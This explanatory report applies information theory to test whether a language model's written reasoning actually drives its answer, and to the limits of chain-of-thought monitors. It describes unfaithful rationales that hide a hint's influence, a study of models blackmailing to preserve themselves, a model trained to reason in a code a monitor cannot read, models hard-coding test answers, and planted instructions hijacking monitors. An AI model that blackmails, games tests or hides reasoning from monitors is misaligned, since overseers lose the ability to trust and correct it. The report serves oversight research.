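# Information-theoretic tests of whether a model's explanation carries its decision

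## What the tests ask and the terms they use

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, and it often gives an explanation with its answer. Developers train models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read that reasoning to find out why a model gave its answer. But the explanation may have nothing to do with the answer. One family of tests uses information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, to measure how strongly the explanation and the answer depend on each other. A high score is meant to show that the explanation carries the decision.

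*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) gives an example of the difficulty. A language model received a school science question about an Arizona desert where scientists had found large areas of fossilized wood. It had to choose whether the ancient environment there was (A) forest, (B) desert, (C) glacier or (D) grasslands. The model wrote that fossilized wood indicates that trees once grew there, that deserts typically lack trees, that trees dominate forests, and that neither glaciers nor grasslands would leave such wood. It then answered B, desert. The researchers added a sentence before the same question saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The model repeated its first three points in almost the same words, left out glaciers and grasslands, and answered A, forest, without mentioning the professor in its reasoning.

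The hint happened to point to the right answer. The same three observations come before both answers, and they favour forest. Someone who read only the first explanation would therefore have guessed the model's output incorrectly, and someone who read only the second would have thought that the model had worked the answer out from the evidence. Other explanations also omit hints that influenced the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of 10,506 hint-influenced responses from 12 open-weight reasoning models.

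### Three claims

In this report, a *rationale* is the text a model gives as the reasoning for its output, whether the model writes it before or after the output. The claim that a rationale "explains" an output can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

A rationale can carry a model's decision in the sense that it *predicts* the output, so a reader who has the rationale guesses the output better than a reader who lacks it. This standard is easy to meet. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a rationale can carry information about the output because it explains the output after the fact, or because it contains excerpts of the output. If a model answers "forest" and then writes a paragraph defending that answer, a reader can infer the answer from the paragraph even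 though the paragraph contributed nothing to it.

To say that a rationale carries a decision can mean that the rationale *influences* the output, so that a different rationale would have led to a different output. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call this necessity and stress that it can't be established from transcripts alone, because someone has to change the rationale and see what happens to the answer. Such an intervention is usually written do(Z=z), which means setting the rationale to z from outside. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), for instance, the experimenters insert into the model's reasoning a fragment that tells it to leave out an expected element of the answer, such as Einstein, on the grounds that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted the name.

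Or it can mean that the rationale's *stated content*, the considerations it names, is the reason for the output. A rationale can influence the output without meeting this standard. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, studied difficult medical diagnoses that the model had less than a 1% chance of giving unless it wrote out its reasoning first, so the diagnoses depended on that reasoning. The patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and the model almost never mentioned it.

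A model's stated reason can also have little effect on its decision. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied a scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves, and write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." The researchers regenerated the text from that point on until no such sentence remained anywhere in the rationale. This barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had a larger effect.

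### How a model writes a rationale and an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far it computes a probability for every token it knows, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Write X for the prompt, Z for the rationale and O for the output, with small letters for particular values. The probability of a rationale with T tokens is then a product with one factor per token:

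p(z|x) = p(z₁|x) · p(z₂|x,z₁) · … · p(z_T|x,z₁,…,z_T₋₁)

After completing the rationale, the model generates the output in the same way, and the product of the output tokens' conditional probabilities is p(o|x,z). One rationale and its output make a *rollout*. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same rollout every time, whereas drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities gives many different rollouts. Macar and colleagues argue that a single rationale is a poor basis for claims about what caused an answer, because the model defines a distribution over rationales.

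The model has access to both the prompt (X) and the rationale (Z) when it produces the output (O), so the prompt can affect the output either through the rationale or directly. The direct route is called a *bypass*. Anwar and colleagues draw this as the graph X → Z, (X,Z) → O, (X,O) → Y, where Y is a property of the output that an overseer cares about, such as whether code cheats its tests. The graph fits a *chain of thought*, which is a rationale that comes before the output. If the rationale comes after the output, the arrow between Z and O is reversed.

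Overseers rely on a chain of thought largely because it also serves as a kind of working memory. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token. Any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the text, which people can read by default. If the most dangerous acts need long planning, a *monitor*, meaning a person or model that reads the rationale, has a chance to catch them. Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't need to, and evaluators have already caught misbehaviour from phrases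 such as "Let's hack." Korbak and colleagues do not expect monitoring to keep working by itself. Training that rewards reasoning for looking good could undermine it, as could new designs that reason without text, and even on hard tasks the incriminating part may stay out of the rationale. They want developers to measure how well monitoring works and publish the results. Researchers have proposed faithfulness tests as a substitute for that measurement, but Korbak and colleagues think these tests do not separate reasoning the model needed to write from reasoning it merely tends to write.

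### Information in bits

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a quantity. For the output it is

H(O) = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outputs. Two equally likely answers give 1 bit, a 90/10 split gives 0.47 bits, and a certain answer gives 0. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers the fossil question many times with random sampling. Each rationale favours forest or desert, and so does each output, in these proportions:

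| | Output: forest | Output: desert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale favours forest | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rationale favours desert | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Without the rationale the two outputs are equally likely, so H(O) is 1 bit. A reader who has the rationale faces an 80/20 split instead, whichever way the rationale leans, and the entropy of that split is 0.722 bits. This is the conditional entropy H(O|Z). *Mutual information* is the reduction:

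I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits

*KL divergence* gives another way to the same number. It measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. It is 0.278 bits from the 80/20 split to the even split and 0.322 bits in the opposite direction, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Mutual information is the average divergence of the output's distribution given the rationale from its distribution without the rationale. It is also the divergence of the whole table from the table that independence would produce, with 0.25 in every cell. Researchers also use KL divergence on its own as an effect size. When Macar and colleagues removed the self-preservation content, the divergence between the decisions with and without it was a few thousandths of a bit at most.

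According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent. It can therefore detect dependence that an ordinary correlation can miss because the relationship does not follow a straight line. It is also symmetric, meaning I(O;Z) equals I(Z;O), so it cannot distinguish a rationale that shaped the output from an output that shaped the rationale, and the table above would be the same in either case.

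The table covers a single prompt. Over many prompts the usual quantity is *conditional mutual information*,

I(O;Z|X) = H(O|X) − H(O|X,Z)

which is what the rationale adds for a reader who already has the prompt. The difference from I(O;Z) can be total. Take two questions in equal numbers, and let the model always favour and answer forest on one, and always favour and answer desert on the other. Pooled over both, I(O;Z) is a full bit. Within each question nothing varies, so I(O;Z|X) is zero, and all the apparent dependence came from the questions. It can go the other way too. Take one question in two equally common versions, with forest as option A in one and as option B in the other, and record only the letter of the answer. Let the model favour forest half the time and always answer in line with its rationale. The letter A now goes with forest and desert rationales equally often, so I(O;Z)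 is zero, while I(O;Z|X) is 1 bit.

With greedy decoding, each prompt has only one possible output, so no uncertainty about the output remains for the rationale to reduce, and I(O;Z|X) is zero whether or not the rationale affects the answer. A zero therefore doesn't show that the rationale has no effect, since the answer might still have changed if an experimenter had substituted a different rationale.

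Swapping the prompt and the rationale gives I(O;X|Z), which measures how much the prompt still tells a reader about the answer once they have the rationale. Jia and colleagues call a rationale *complete* when this value is close to zero, and they take a large value as a sign of a bypass. In the fossil case, a reader who has the three observations still learns a good deal about the answer from whether the prompt mentioned the professor.

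The *data processing inequality* limits all these quantities. Processing a rationale, whether deterministically or randomly, cannot increase the information it carries about the output. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe a chain in which a provider summarizes the raw reasoning, then turns the summary into an explanation for users, and each step can drop the hedging and backtracking that a monitor would need. In the invented example, a summarizer that reports the wrong leaning one time in ten reduces the information from 0.278 bits to 0.173.

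The rule holds only if the summarizer works from the rationale alone. A summarizer that also sees the final answer can write a summary with more information about the output than the original reasoning had, which would make the summary look like the better explanation. The rule also doesn't cover usable information, which is how much a given reader can extract, so a short summary may well serve a hurried reader better than the full text.

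### Faithfulness, monitorability and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard account of two of these terms in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's decision. They give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then comments on another model's decisions. Its comments may be very plausible, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge might read a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take the attached explanation for the model's actual grounds. People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would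 not need it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against a yes-or-no verdict, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and a critic can always find a case where it fails. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Researchers can't observe the decision process directly, so they use proxies, including mutual-information scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that proxies for faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions from one task or model to the next.

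Bürger and colleagues adopt a definition of *monitorability* as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's ...". It therefore depends on the monitor and the property as well as the text, and an explanation can be monitorable or faithful without being both. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some code, another model's security analysis of it, that model's final answer and the reference answer, and asked whether the analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. For one of the models studied, the jury was right 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have been right 53% of the time. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well on the same material, which suggests that the problem was the jury rather than the material. In another experiment, a monitor had to identify the answers that a false appeal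 to authority had changed. It classified all 22 cases correctly, but so did a rule that used only the final answer and not the reasoning.

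## When dependence between rationale and output is causal

A rationale can predict an output without influencing it. Less obviously, it can be decisive for an output and still share no information with it. Both cases are easiest to see in invented models where every probability is known.

### Five toy models

The answer in each of these models is either forest or desert, so its entropy is at most one bit. An experimenter can carry out do(Z=z) by replacing the rationale with another.

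- *Coin.* There is one prompt. A fair coin picks a rationale for forest or a rationale for desert, and the model answers as the rationale argues.
- *Afterthought.* There is one prompt. The coin picks the answer, and the model then writes a rationale for whichever answer came up.
- *Fixed text.* The model always writes the same rationale for forest and always answers forest. If an experimenter handed it a rationale for desert, it would answer desert.
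- *Common cause.* Half the prompts hint at forest and half at desert. The model writes a rationale that agrees with the hint, then takes its answer straight from the hint and ignores the rationale.
- *Filler.* The right answer is forest for half the prompts and desert for the other half. The model finds it only if it writes at least twenty tokens first, and otherwise says forest. The words make no difference, and the model picks at random between two stock paragraphs.

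| Model | I(O;Z), bits | The same given the prompt X, bits | Effect of do(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 | 1 | The answer follows the new rationale |
| Afterthought | 1 | 1 | None |
| Fixed text | 0 | 0 | The answer follows the new rationale |
| Common cause | 1 | 0 | None |
| Filler | 0 | 0 | Rewording changes nothing; deletion changes the answer on half the prompts |

Conditioning on the prompt removes the false alarm in the common-cause model but not in the afterthought model, whose scores are identical to the coin model's. Scores of zero are no more reliable, since the rationale affects the output in two of the three models that score zero given the prompt.

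Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, built real counterparts of the coin and afterthought models for driving and for robot manipulation from camera images. The probability of a rationale and an action is p(z|x) · p(o|x,z) in their think-then-act order and p(o|x) · p(z|x,o) in their decide-then-explain order. Any joint distribution p(z,o|x) factors both ways, so identifying which order produced the data takes an intervention. When the researchers replaced the think-then-act model's reasoning with an incorrect trace and left the images unchanged, its F1 score on navigation, which combines precision and recall, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. In the other order the reasoning comes too late to affect the action, and the researchers record its contribution as "N/A" rather than zero. Their decide-then-explain models also performed better, though they were trained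 differently too.

### Why a positive score is enough for a chain of thought

With an ordinary chain of thought, the order is known and so is the mechanism. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write that mechanism as a structural causal model, a list of functions that compute each quantity from its direct causes and some independent noise. To pick each token, a sampler combines the network's probabilities with fresh noise. The model keeps no memory apart from the text. Call the noise behind the rationale's tokens U_Z and the noise behind the output's tokens U_O. Then, for some functions g and h,

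Z = g(X, U_Z)

O = h(X, Z, U_O)

and U_O is independent of both X and U_Z.

Suppose an experimenter pastes the text z after the prompt x and lets the model answer. The probability of the output o is

p(o|x,do(z)) = P(h(x,z,U_O) = o)

Now suppose the model wrote z by itself. That tells an observer something about U_Z, because only some values of the noise lead to z, but it tells the observer nothing about U_O. Hence

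p(o|x,z) = P(h(x,z,U_O) = o | X=x, g(x,U_Z)=z) = P(h(x,z,U_O) = o)

which is the same number. Observing a rationale and imposing it give the same distribution over outputs, for every rationale the model can write.

The rest follows from writing the conditional mutual information as an average divergence:

I(O;Z|X) = Σ p(x) Σ p(z|x) D(p(O|x,z) ‖ p(O|x))

If I(O;Z|X) is positive, then for at least one prompt the model sometimes writes rationales that lead to different output distributions. Swapping one of these rationales for another changes the probabilities of the answers. A positive value therefore shows that the text influences the output, even without an experiment. This is consistent with the point by Jia and colleagues that nobody can establish influence from transcripts alone, because the argument also uses knowledge of how the transcripts were produced.

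A test of whether the rationale causes the output must condition on the prompt. Observing only the rationale z gives p(o|z) for the output o, which averages p(o|x,z) over the prompts x that tend to occur with z. Intervening on z regardless of the prompt instead averages p(o|x,z) over all prompts in their usual proportions. In the common-cause model, these two averages differ as much as possible. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* gives a general method, which is to find a set of variables that accounts for all common causes and then compute the mutual information conditional on that set. For a chain of thought, the prompt is such a set.

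A score of zero proves much less, because the equality between observing and imposing a rationale covers only rationales that the model can write. Rationales it cannot write may still affect the output, as in the fixed-text model. In principle, the final layer of a language model gives every token some probability, so pure sampling could produce any text. But Chatzi and colleagues note that common practice restricts the sampler to the most likely tokens, and even without that restriction, no feasible number of rollouts would reach most texts.

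Mutual information also depends only on the distributions, so a positive score doesn't show whether a different rationale would have changed the answer in a particular rollout. Suppose the answer "forest" has probability 0.8 after one rationale and 0.2 after another, and a rollout contains the first rationale and the answer "forest". The chance that this rollout would still have produced "forest" with the second rationale could be anywhere from 0 to 25%, depending on how the sampler turns noise into tokens. Chatzi and colleagues therefore fix one sampling mechanism and reuse the same noise to determine how a given text would have continued.

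### Where the argument fails

An explanation that comes after the answer is not an input to the function h, so the derivation does not apply to it. The other failures are harder to spot because the explanation still appears before the answer.

Suppose a provider hides a model's raw reasoning and shows a summary instead. A coin flip determines the conclusion of the raw reasoning, the answer follows that conclusion, and the summarizer reports it accurately. Given the prompt, the summary and the answer share one full bit of information, but editing the summary would not change the answer because the model never reads it. The score is still useful. If the summarizer worked without seeing the answer, the data processing inequality implies that the raw reasoning carries at least as much information about the answer as the summary does, so the hidden reasoning did influence the answer.

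Some models do part of their reasoning in latent steps, without text. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats these steps as hidden states, which are vectors of numbers, and intervenes on them. In an ordinary model, the text determines the hidden states, so feeding in the same text recovers them. If the latent steps involve their own random draws, they can affect both the visible text and the answer, and conditioning on the prompt will not remove this common cause.

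An incomplete record of the prompt causes a similar problem. If the hint in the common-cause model is in a system prompt missing from the evaluator's log, the recorded prompt is the same every time and I(O;Z|X) rises from zero to one bit, even though the rationale still has no effect on the output.

This is more likely with agents, because their environment has a state of its own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so in records of the expert's play, opening a box is followed by a prize with probability 1. A model that imitates the expert without this knowledge gets the prize half the time, so the probability under intervention is 1/2. The two probabilities differ because the prize's location caused both the expert's choice and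 the result. When the location is part of the record, conditioning and intervening agree again, as they did for the chain of thought. For a language model agent, X therefore has to include every tool result, file and message that the model read before it wrote the rationale. For the same reason, it isn't safe to pool the model's own transcripts with ones in which a better-informed person took some of the steps.

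Selection can also create dependence between rationale and answer. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) mentions methods that generate several chains of thought and keep the one that does best on a faithfulness test. If a model's rationale and answer are independent fair coin flips, and a filter keeps only the rollouts where they agree, the remaining rollouts show one bit of mutual information between the two, all of which comes from the filter.

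### Influence of the text and influence of its meaning

Even where the argument holds, it applies to the rationale only as a string of characters. If we replace each distinct rationale with a different unreadable code word, I(O;Z|X) stays the same, so it cannot depend on what the rationale means to a reader.

The most common harmless-looking case is a rationale that contains the answer. If five sentences of argument end with "so the answer is forest" and the model then says forest, its output may depend only on the last sentence. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tested how much such text helps another model. They cut one model's reasoning into ten segments, gave a second model longer and longer portions, and made it answer immediately after each one. They looked at problems that the first model had solved and the second eventually got right. On AIME, a mathematics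 competition, 94.5% of the second model's first correct answers came at or after the point where the text states the answer. When the second model could continue the reasoning before answering, 88.11% came before that point. So the text did contain useful reasoning, but a reader that had to answer immediately mostly relied on the stated answer. Copying is especially easy in mathematics problems whose answer is a single number. On the knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct answers under forced answering came before the text gave the answer, probably because the readers already knew much of the material. These figures describe one model reading another's text, and a model may use its own text differently.

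A rationale can also come before the answer and still be written to fit it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares reasoning from models that had seen the correct answer with reasoning from models that had not. The correct answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of cases when the model had seen it and 26.6% when it had not. Telling the models to derive the answer first lowered the 47.4% rate only to 36.0%. When the answer appears that early, all the reasoning after it may have no effect on the final output, and a score for the whole text wouldn't reveal that.

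A private code is rarer and more worrying. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044 while making a monitor predict that it would get them wrong. They added a reward for information between the reasoning and the answer. One of five runs ended with reasoning that the monitor could not decode, and that run had by far the highest information estimate, so the least readable text can get the highest score. The model also became much worse at the equations, so the result is not evidence that a model of this size can reason well in code.

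### The ceiling set by the output's entropy

Entropy is never negative, so

I(O;Z|X) = H(O|X) − H(O|X,Z) ≤ H(O|X)

The rationale cannot remove more uncertainty than there was. For a model that answers forest 90% of the time, the score is at most 0.47 bits, at 99% it is at most 0.08 bits, and a model that always gives the same answer scores zero however it reasons, as under greedy decoding. Since training usually makes a model more consistent, the score can fall while the model's reliance on its reasoning stays where it was. Jia and colleagues ran into a related problem with a measure that masks part of the text, which became unreliable once the answers were almost certain. (In deterministic networks with continuous values the trouble is the reverse, and mutual information can be infinite.)

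The score also cannot exceed H(Z|X), the uncertainty about the rationale itself. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrate this kind of limit with a lottery. Winning greatly changes a person's spending, but so few people win that the entropy of winning is close to zero, and so the mutual information between winning and spending is too. The average difference in spending between winners and losers would still be large, because it does not depend on how rare winners are.

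Averaging can hide the case that matters most for oversight. Suppose one rationale in a thousand contains a plan to cheat, and the model cheats exactly when its rationale contains such a plan. The average information is 0.011 bits, but the divergence for that one rationale, D(p(O|x,z) ‖ p(O|x)), is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. Schamberg and colleagues argue for measures defined for a specific value of the cause for this reason, and an evaluator who cares about rare misconduct has good reason to report each divergence as well as the average.

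### Measuring the bypass

A large I(X;O|Z), the information the prompt adds about the output once the rationale is known, suggests that the output bypasses the rationale. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as I(X;O|Z) = 0, or equivalently p(o|x,z) = p(o|z), so that the prompt affects the output only through the chain of thought. In the filler model, I(X;O|Z) is a full bit, as it should be, because the stock paragraphs contain no information about the answer.

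In the common-cause model, I(X;O|Z) is zero even though the answer comes entirely by the direct route. The rationale repeats the hint, so once the rationale is known, the prompt adds no information about the answer, whichever of the two the model used. Real rationales often repeat their prompts too. I(X;O|Z) cannot exceed H(X|Z), the uncertainty about the prompt that remains after reading the rationale, and H(X|Z) is close to zero when a chain of thought restates its question. Over a set of varied questions, a small I(X;O|Z) may therefore mean only that the rationales identify their questions.

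Large values are also ambiguous. Suppose the fossil question has two versions, with forest as option A in one and option B in the other, and a model's letter always matches its written reasoning. A reader who has only the reasoning cannot tell which letter to expect, so I(X;O|Z) is 1 bit. The reasoning leaves out the order of the options, but that does not make it unfaithful.

A better test keeps the rationale fixed and changes the prompt. Wang and colleagues prove that I(X;O|Z) is at most the average KL divergence between the output distributions for two prompts that could both have led to the same rationale. An experimenter can also pair a rationale with prompts that would never have produced it, for instance by adding a misleading hint to the question. If the answer changes, the hint influenced it through something other than the rationale's words. This influence may be indirect. The model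 computes the hidden states at the rationale's tokens with access to the prompt, so they can carry information from the prompt that the words omit, even when the answer's direct access to the prompt is blocked. Wang and colleagues count this as influence through the chain of thought, although it bypasses the text, which is all a reader may have.

### Imposing a distribution on the rationale

A sixth model, the *relay*, receives a prompt that hints at forest or desert. Its rationale always agrees with the hint, and its answer always follows the rationale. Its transcripts are identical to those of the common-cause model, so I(O;Z|X) is again zero, although here swapping the rationale would change every answer. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) analyses a mechanism of this kind and shows how the information falls to zero. I(O;Z|X) is 0.47 bits when the rationale agrees with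 the hint 90% of the time, 0.08 bits at 99%, and zero at 100%, even though the answer copies the rationale throughout. Whether the rationale causes the answer depends on how the model would respond to a prompt for forest followed by a rationale for desert, and at 100% agreement that pair never occurs.

Measures from the literature on causality deal with this by imposing values of Z instead of waiting for them. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare their approach to following a river's water by adding a dye that the river does not normally contain. Their *information flow* is mutual information with interventions in place of observations:

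I(Z→O) = Σ p(z) Σ p(o|do(z)) log₂ [ p(o|do(z)) / Σ p(z′) p(o|do(z′)) ]

The last sum runs over all rationales z′. The flow is 1 bit in the relay model and zero in the common-cause model, as it should be. One of their examples shows why observation alone cannot separate such cases. Two nodes receive the same fair random bit, so they always agree, and a third node reads both. In one version, the third node copies the first. In the other, it copies the first only when the two agree and outputs a fair random bit when they differ. Both versions produce the same observed data, but the flow from the first node to the third, with the second held fixed by intervention, is 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the other.

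Ay and Polani's measure has a second form that holds another variable fixed in this way. For a visible chain of thought with the prompt held fixed, this form equals the conditional mutual information I(O;Z|X). This is because the model still writes its usual rationales when a prompt is imposed, and p(o|x,do(z)) equals p(o|x,z) by the identification argument. Intervening on the rationales therefore adds nothing unless it changes their distribution.

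Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, object to both forms of information flow. With the prompt held fixed, the relay scores zero. Without that, the lettered fossil question scores zero, because a rationale for forest leads to A and B equally often once the two versions are mixed. They propose to cut the arrow from cause to effect, as one might cut a wire, and to feed the open end with values drawn at random from the cause's overall distribution. In one of their examples the arrow runs from a patient's decision to get vaccinated to infection, and cutting it means handing out the same number of doses at random. *Causal strength* is the KL divergence between the original system and the one with the cut:

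C(Z→O) = Σ p(x,z,o) log₂ [ p(o|x,z) / Σ p(z′) p(o|x,z′) ]

They prove that this splits into two parts:

C(Z→O) = I(O;Z|X) + D(p(O|X) ‖ p_cut(O|X))

where p_cut is the output's distribution after the cut. Neither part can be negative, so conditional mutual information never overstates causal strength and usually understates it. The two are equal when prompt and rationale are independent. In the relay model the first part is zero and the second is 1 bit.

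Causal strength is still computed from rationales that the model writes for some prompt, so the fixed-text model scores zero. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a cause's factual influence from its potential influence, which is the channel capacity, or the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs could produce. They prefer factual influence because data on rare inputs are scarce. This matters less for a language model, since an experimenter can give it any text and observe the response. The next table compares the measures, with capacity calculated for each prompt and then averaged.

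| Model | Information given the prompt | Bypass measure I(X;O given Z) | Causal strength of Z→O | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Afterthought | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Common cause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Filler | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Capacity is above zero exactly when some intervention on the rationale changes the model's answer. But almost any language model will change its answer if the inserted text is strange enough, such as an order to say "desert", so a high capacity is easy to find and is weak evidence about normal use. Causal strength has a milder form of the same problem. Randomly redistributing rationales over a varied set of prompts would mostly put an argument about fossils after a question about something else, and the result would reflect how the model handles irrelevant text.

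There is also no agreed way to add up the effects of the different routes. Schamberg and colleagues use the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of clots. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the pill would make no difference to the overall risk, yet the causal strength of the set of arrows would still be positive. A hint that pushes the answer one way directly and the other way through the rationale would pose the same difficulty. Simoes (2024) is still comparing two causal versions of conditional mutual information.

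An experimenter has to choose which rationales to impose for each prompt, and the result depends on that choice. In the filler model, the result is zero if the experimenter imposes paraphrases of the stock paragraphs, and half a bit if they impose an even mixture of stock paragraphs and empty rationales.

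## How much of the information a reader can use

A mutual-information score assumes a reader who knows every probability and can carry out any computation. Monitors know and can compute far less. They also usually need to know only some things about the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and not how it names its variables. Anwar and colleagues work out what a score for the whole output implies for a monitor that predicts one property of it.

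### From the output to one property

Let Y be the property, and compare two ideal monitors that know the true probabilities and always pick the likeliest value of Y. One has only the prompt and the other has the rationale as well. The difference in their accuracy, the *uplift* δ, satisfies

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

with information in nats. For information in bits, the 2 becomes 1.39.

For a given prompt and rationale, the gain in accuracy is at most the sum of the absolute differences between Y's probabilities with and without the rationale. By Pinsker's inequality, this sum is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence between the two distributions. The average of this divergence over prompts and rationales is I(Y;Z|X), and an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so the average gain is at most the square root of 2I(Y;Z|X).

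The published bound is loose and can safely be halved, because no single value of Y can differ in probability by more than half the sum in the first step. In the first fossil example, where Y is the answer and the rationale carries 0.278 bits about it, the published bound allows an uplift of 62 percentage points and the halved bound allows 31. The true uplift is 30, from 50% to 80%. The bound is much looser for rare events. For the model that cheats once in a thousand rollouts and always writes down its plan, the published bound allows an uplift of 12.6 points. The true uplift is 0.1 points, because a monitor that never flags cheating is already right 99.9% of the time.

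A rationale can carry information about Y and still give no uplift. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of rollouts, and the chance that it cheated is 10% given half of its rationales and 30% given the other half. The rationale then carries 0.047 bits about cheating, but the best guess is still "no" every time. That information would still help someone choose which programs to inspect by hand.

Information about the output splits into a part about Y and a remainder:

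I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

Positive information about the output is necessary for uplift but not sufficient. It is necessary by the chain rule for mutual information, provided that the rationale Z tells a reader nothing more about Y once the prompt X and the output O are known. To see why it is not sufficient, suppose a model writes one of four equally likely programs, which use either a loop or recursion and either solve the task or hard-code the test answers. Let Y be whether the program hard-codes the answers. If the rationale reveals only whether the program will use a loop, then I(O;Z|X) is 1 bit and I(Y;Z|X) is zero.

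Anwar and colleagues add that I(O;Z|X) must be positive whenever a task requires a chain of thought. The filler model from the previous section is a counterexample. It needs its twenty tokens to get half its answers right, but since it always writes them, the prompt alone determines the answer and I(O;Z|X) is zero. The split also holds only if Y depends on just the prompt and the output. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis covers cases where Y is a fact about the model's processing, such as whether the model suspected it was in a test.

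Fano's inequality, another standard result, gives the minimum information for a target accuracy. For a yes-or-no property and an accuracy α of at least one half,

I(Y;Z|X) ≥ H(Y|X) − h(α)

where h(α) is the entropy of a split between α and 1 − α. If the prompt leaves the property balanced, H(Y|X) is 1 bit, and a monitor needs at least 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%. The last nine points cost nearly three quarters as much as the first forty. If the property holds only 10% of the time, 90% accuracy needs no information at all and 99% needs at least 0.388 bits.

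These are minimums, and a monitor can be much less accurate with the same amount of information. If 53.1% of rationales reveal a balanced property and the rest contain no information about it, rationales carry an average of 0.531 bits about the property, but a monitor can be right at best 77% of the time. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) applies the same inequality to a model's own mistakes, using its internal states at successive steps instead of the text. The less information those states accumulate about the correct answer, the higher the model's minimum error rate.

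### Why actual monitors do worse

Anwar and colleagues describe an imperfect monitor as working in two stages. It estimates which outputs are likely after this prompt and rationale, with probabilities q(o|x,z), and then judges whether each output has the property, with probabilities v(y|x,o). Its accuracy falls short of the ideal monitor's by at most √(2ε), where ε is no larger than the sum of two average KL divergences:

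- The *information gap* is the divergence of the model's true output probabilities from q. It is large when the monitor misreads the rationale, for instance because the model reasons in a private code.
- The *elicitation error* is the divergence of the correct judgement about an output from v. It is large when the monitor would misjudge the output even if it could see it.

They expect elicitation error to matter more at present because models have little ability to encode their reasoning. In earlier experiments, misleading justifications in the reasoning distracted monitors, and planted instructions hijacked them.

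If the monitor uses the model's own output probabilities for q, the information gap disappears. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain why, in an earlier experiment, the best monitor for a model trained to obscure its reasoning was that same model. In practice, using the model's own probabilities means letting it continue from its rationale and looking at the outputs. Someone still has to judge those outputs, and a model that is hiding something is a poor choice of judge. A large information gap isn't always a problem, because the gap counts every feature of the output. A monitor that cannot predict variable names has a large gap even if it predicts cheating perfectly.

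An ideal monitor that sees the output is at least as accurate as one that sees only the rationale. The difference in accuracy is at most √(2 I(Y;O|X,Z)), with information again in nats. This bound is large when the rationale leaves open the choices that determine the property. For example, a rationale may describe a correct recursive algorithm, while a later choice about how to pass a large matrix determines whether the program runs out of memory. Yet monitors that read the reasoning have sometimes outperformed monitors that read only the output. Shannon's theory cannot explain this because it does not account for how hard information is to extract.

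### Usable information

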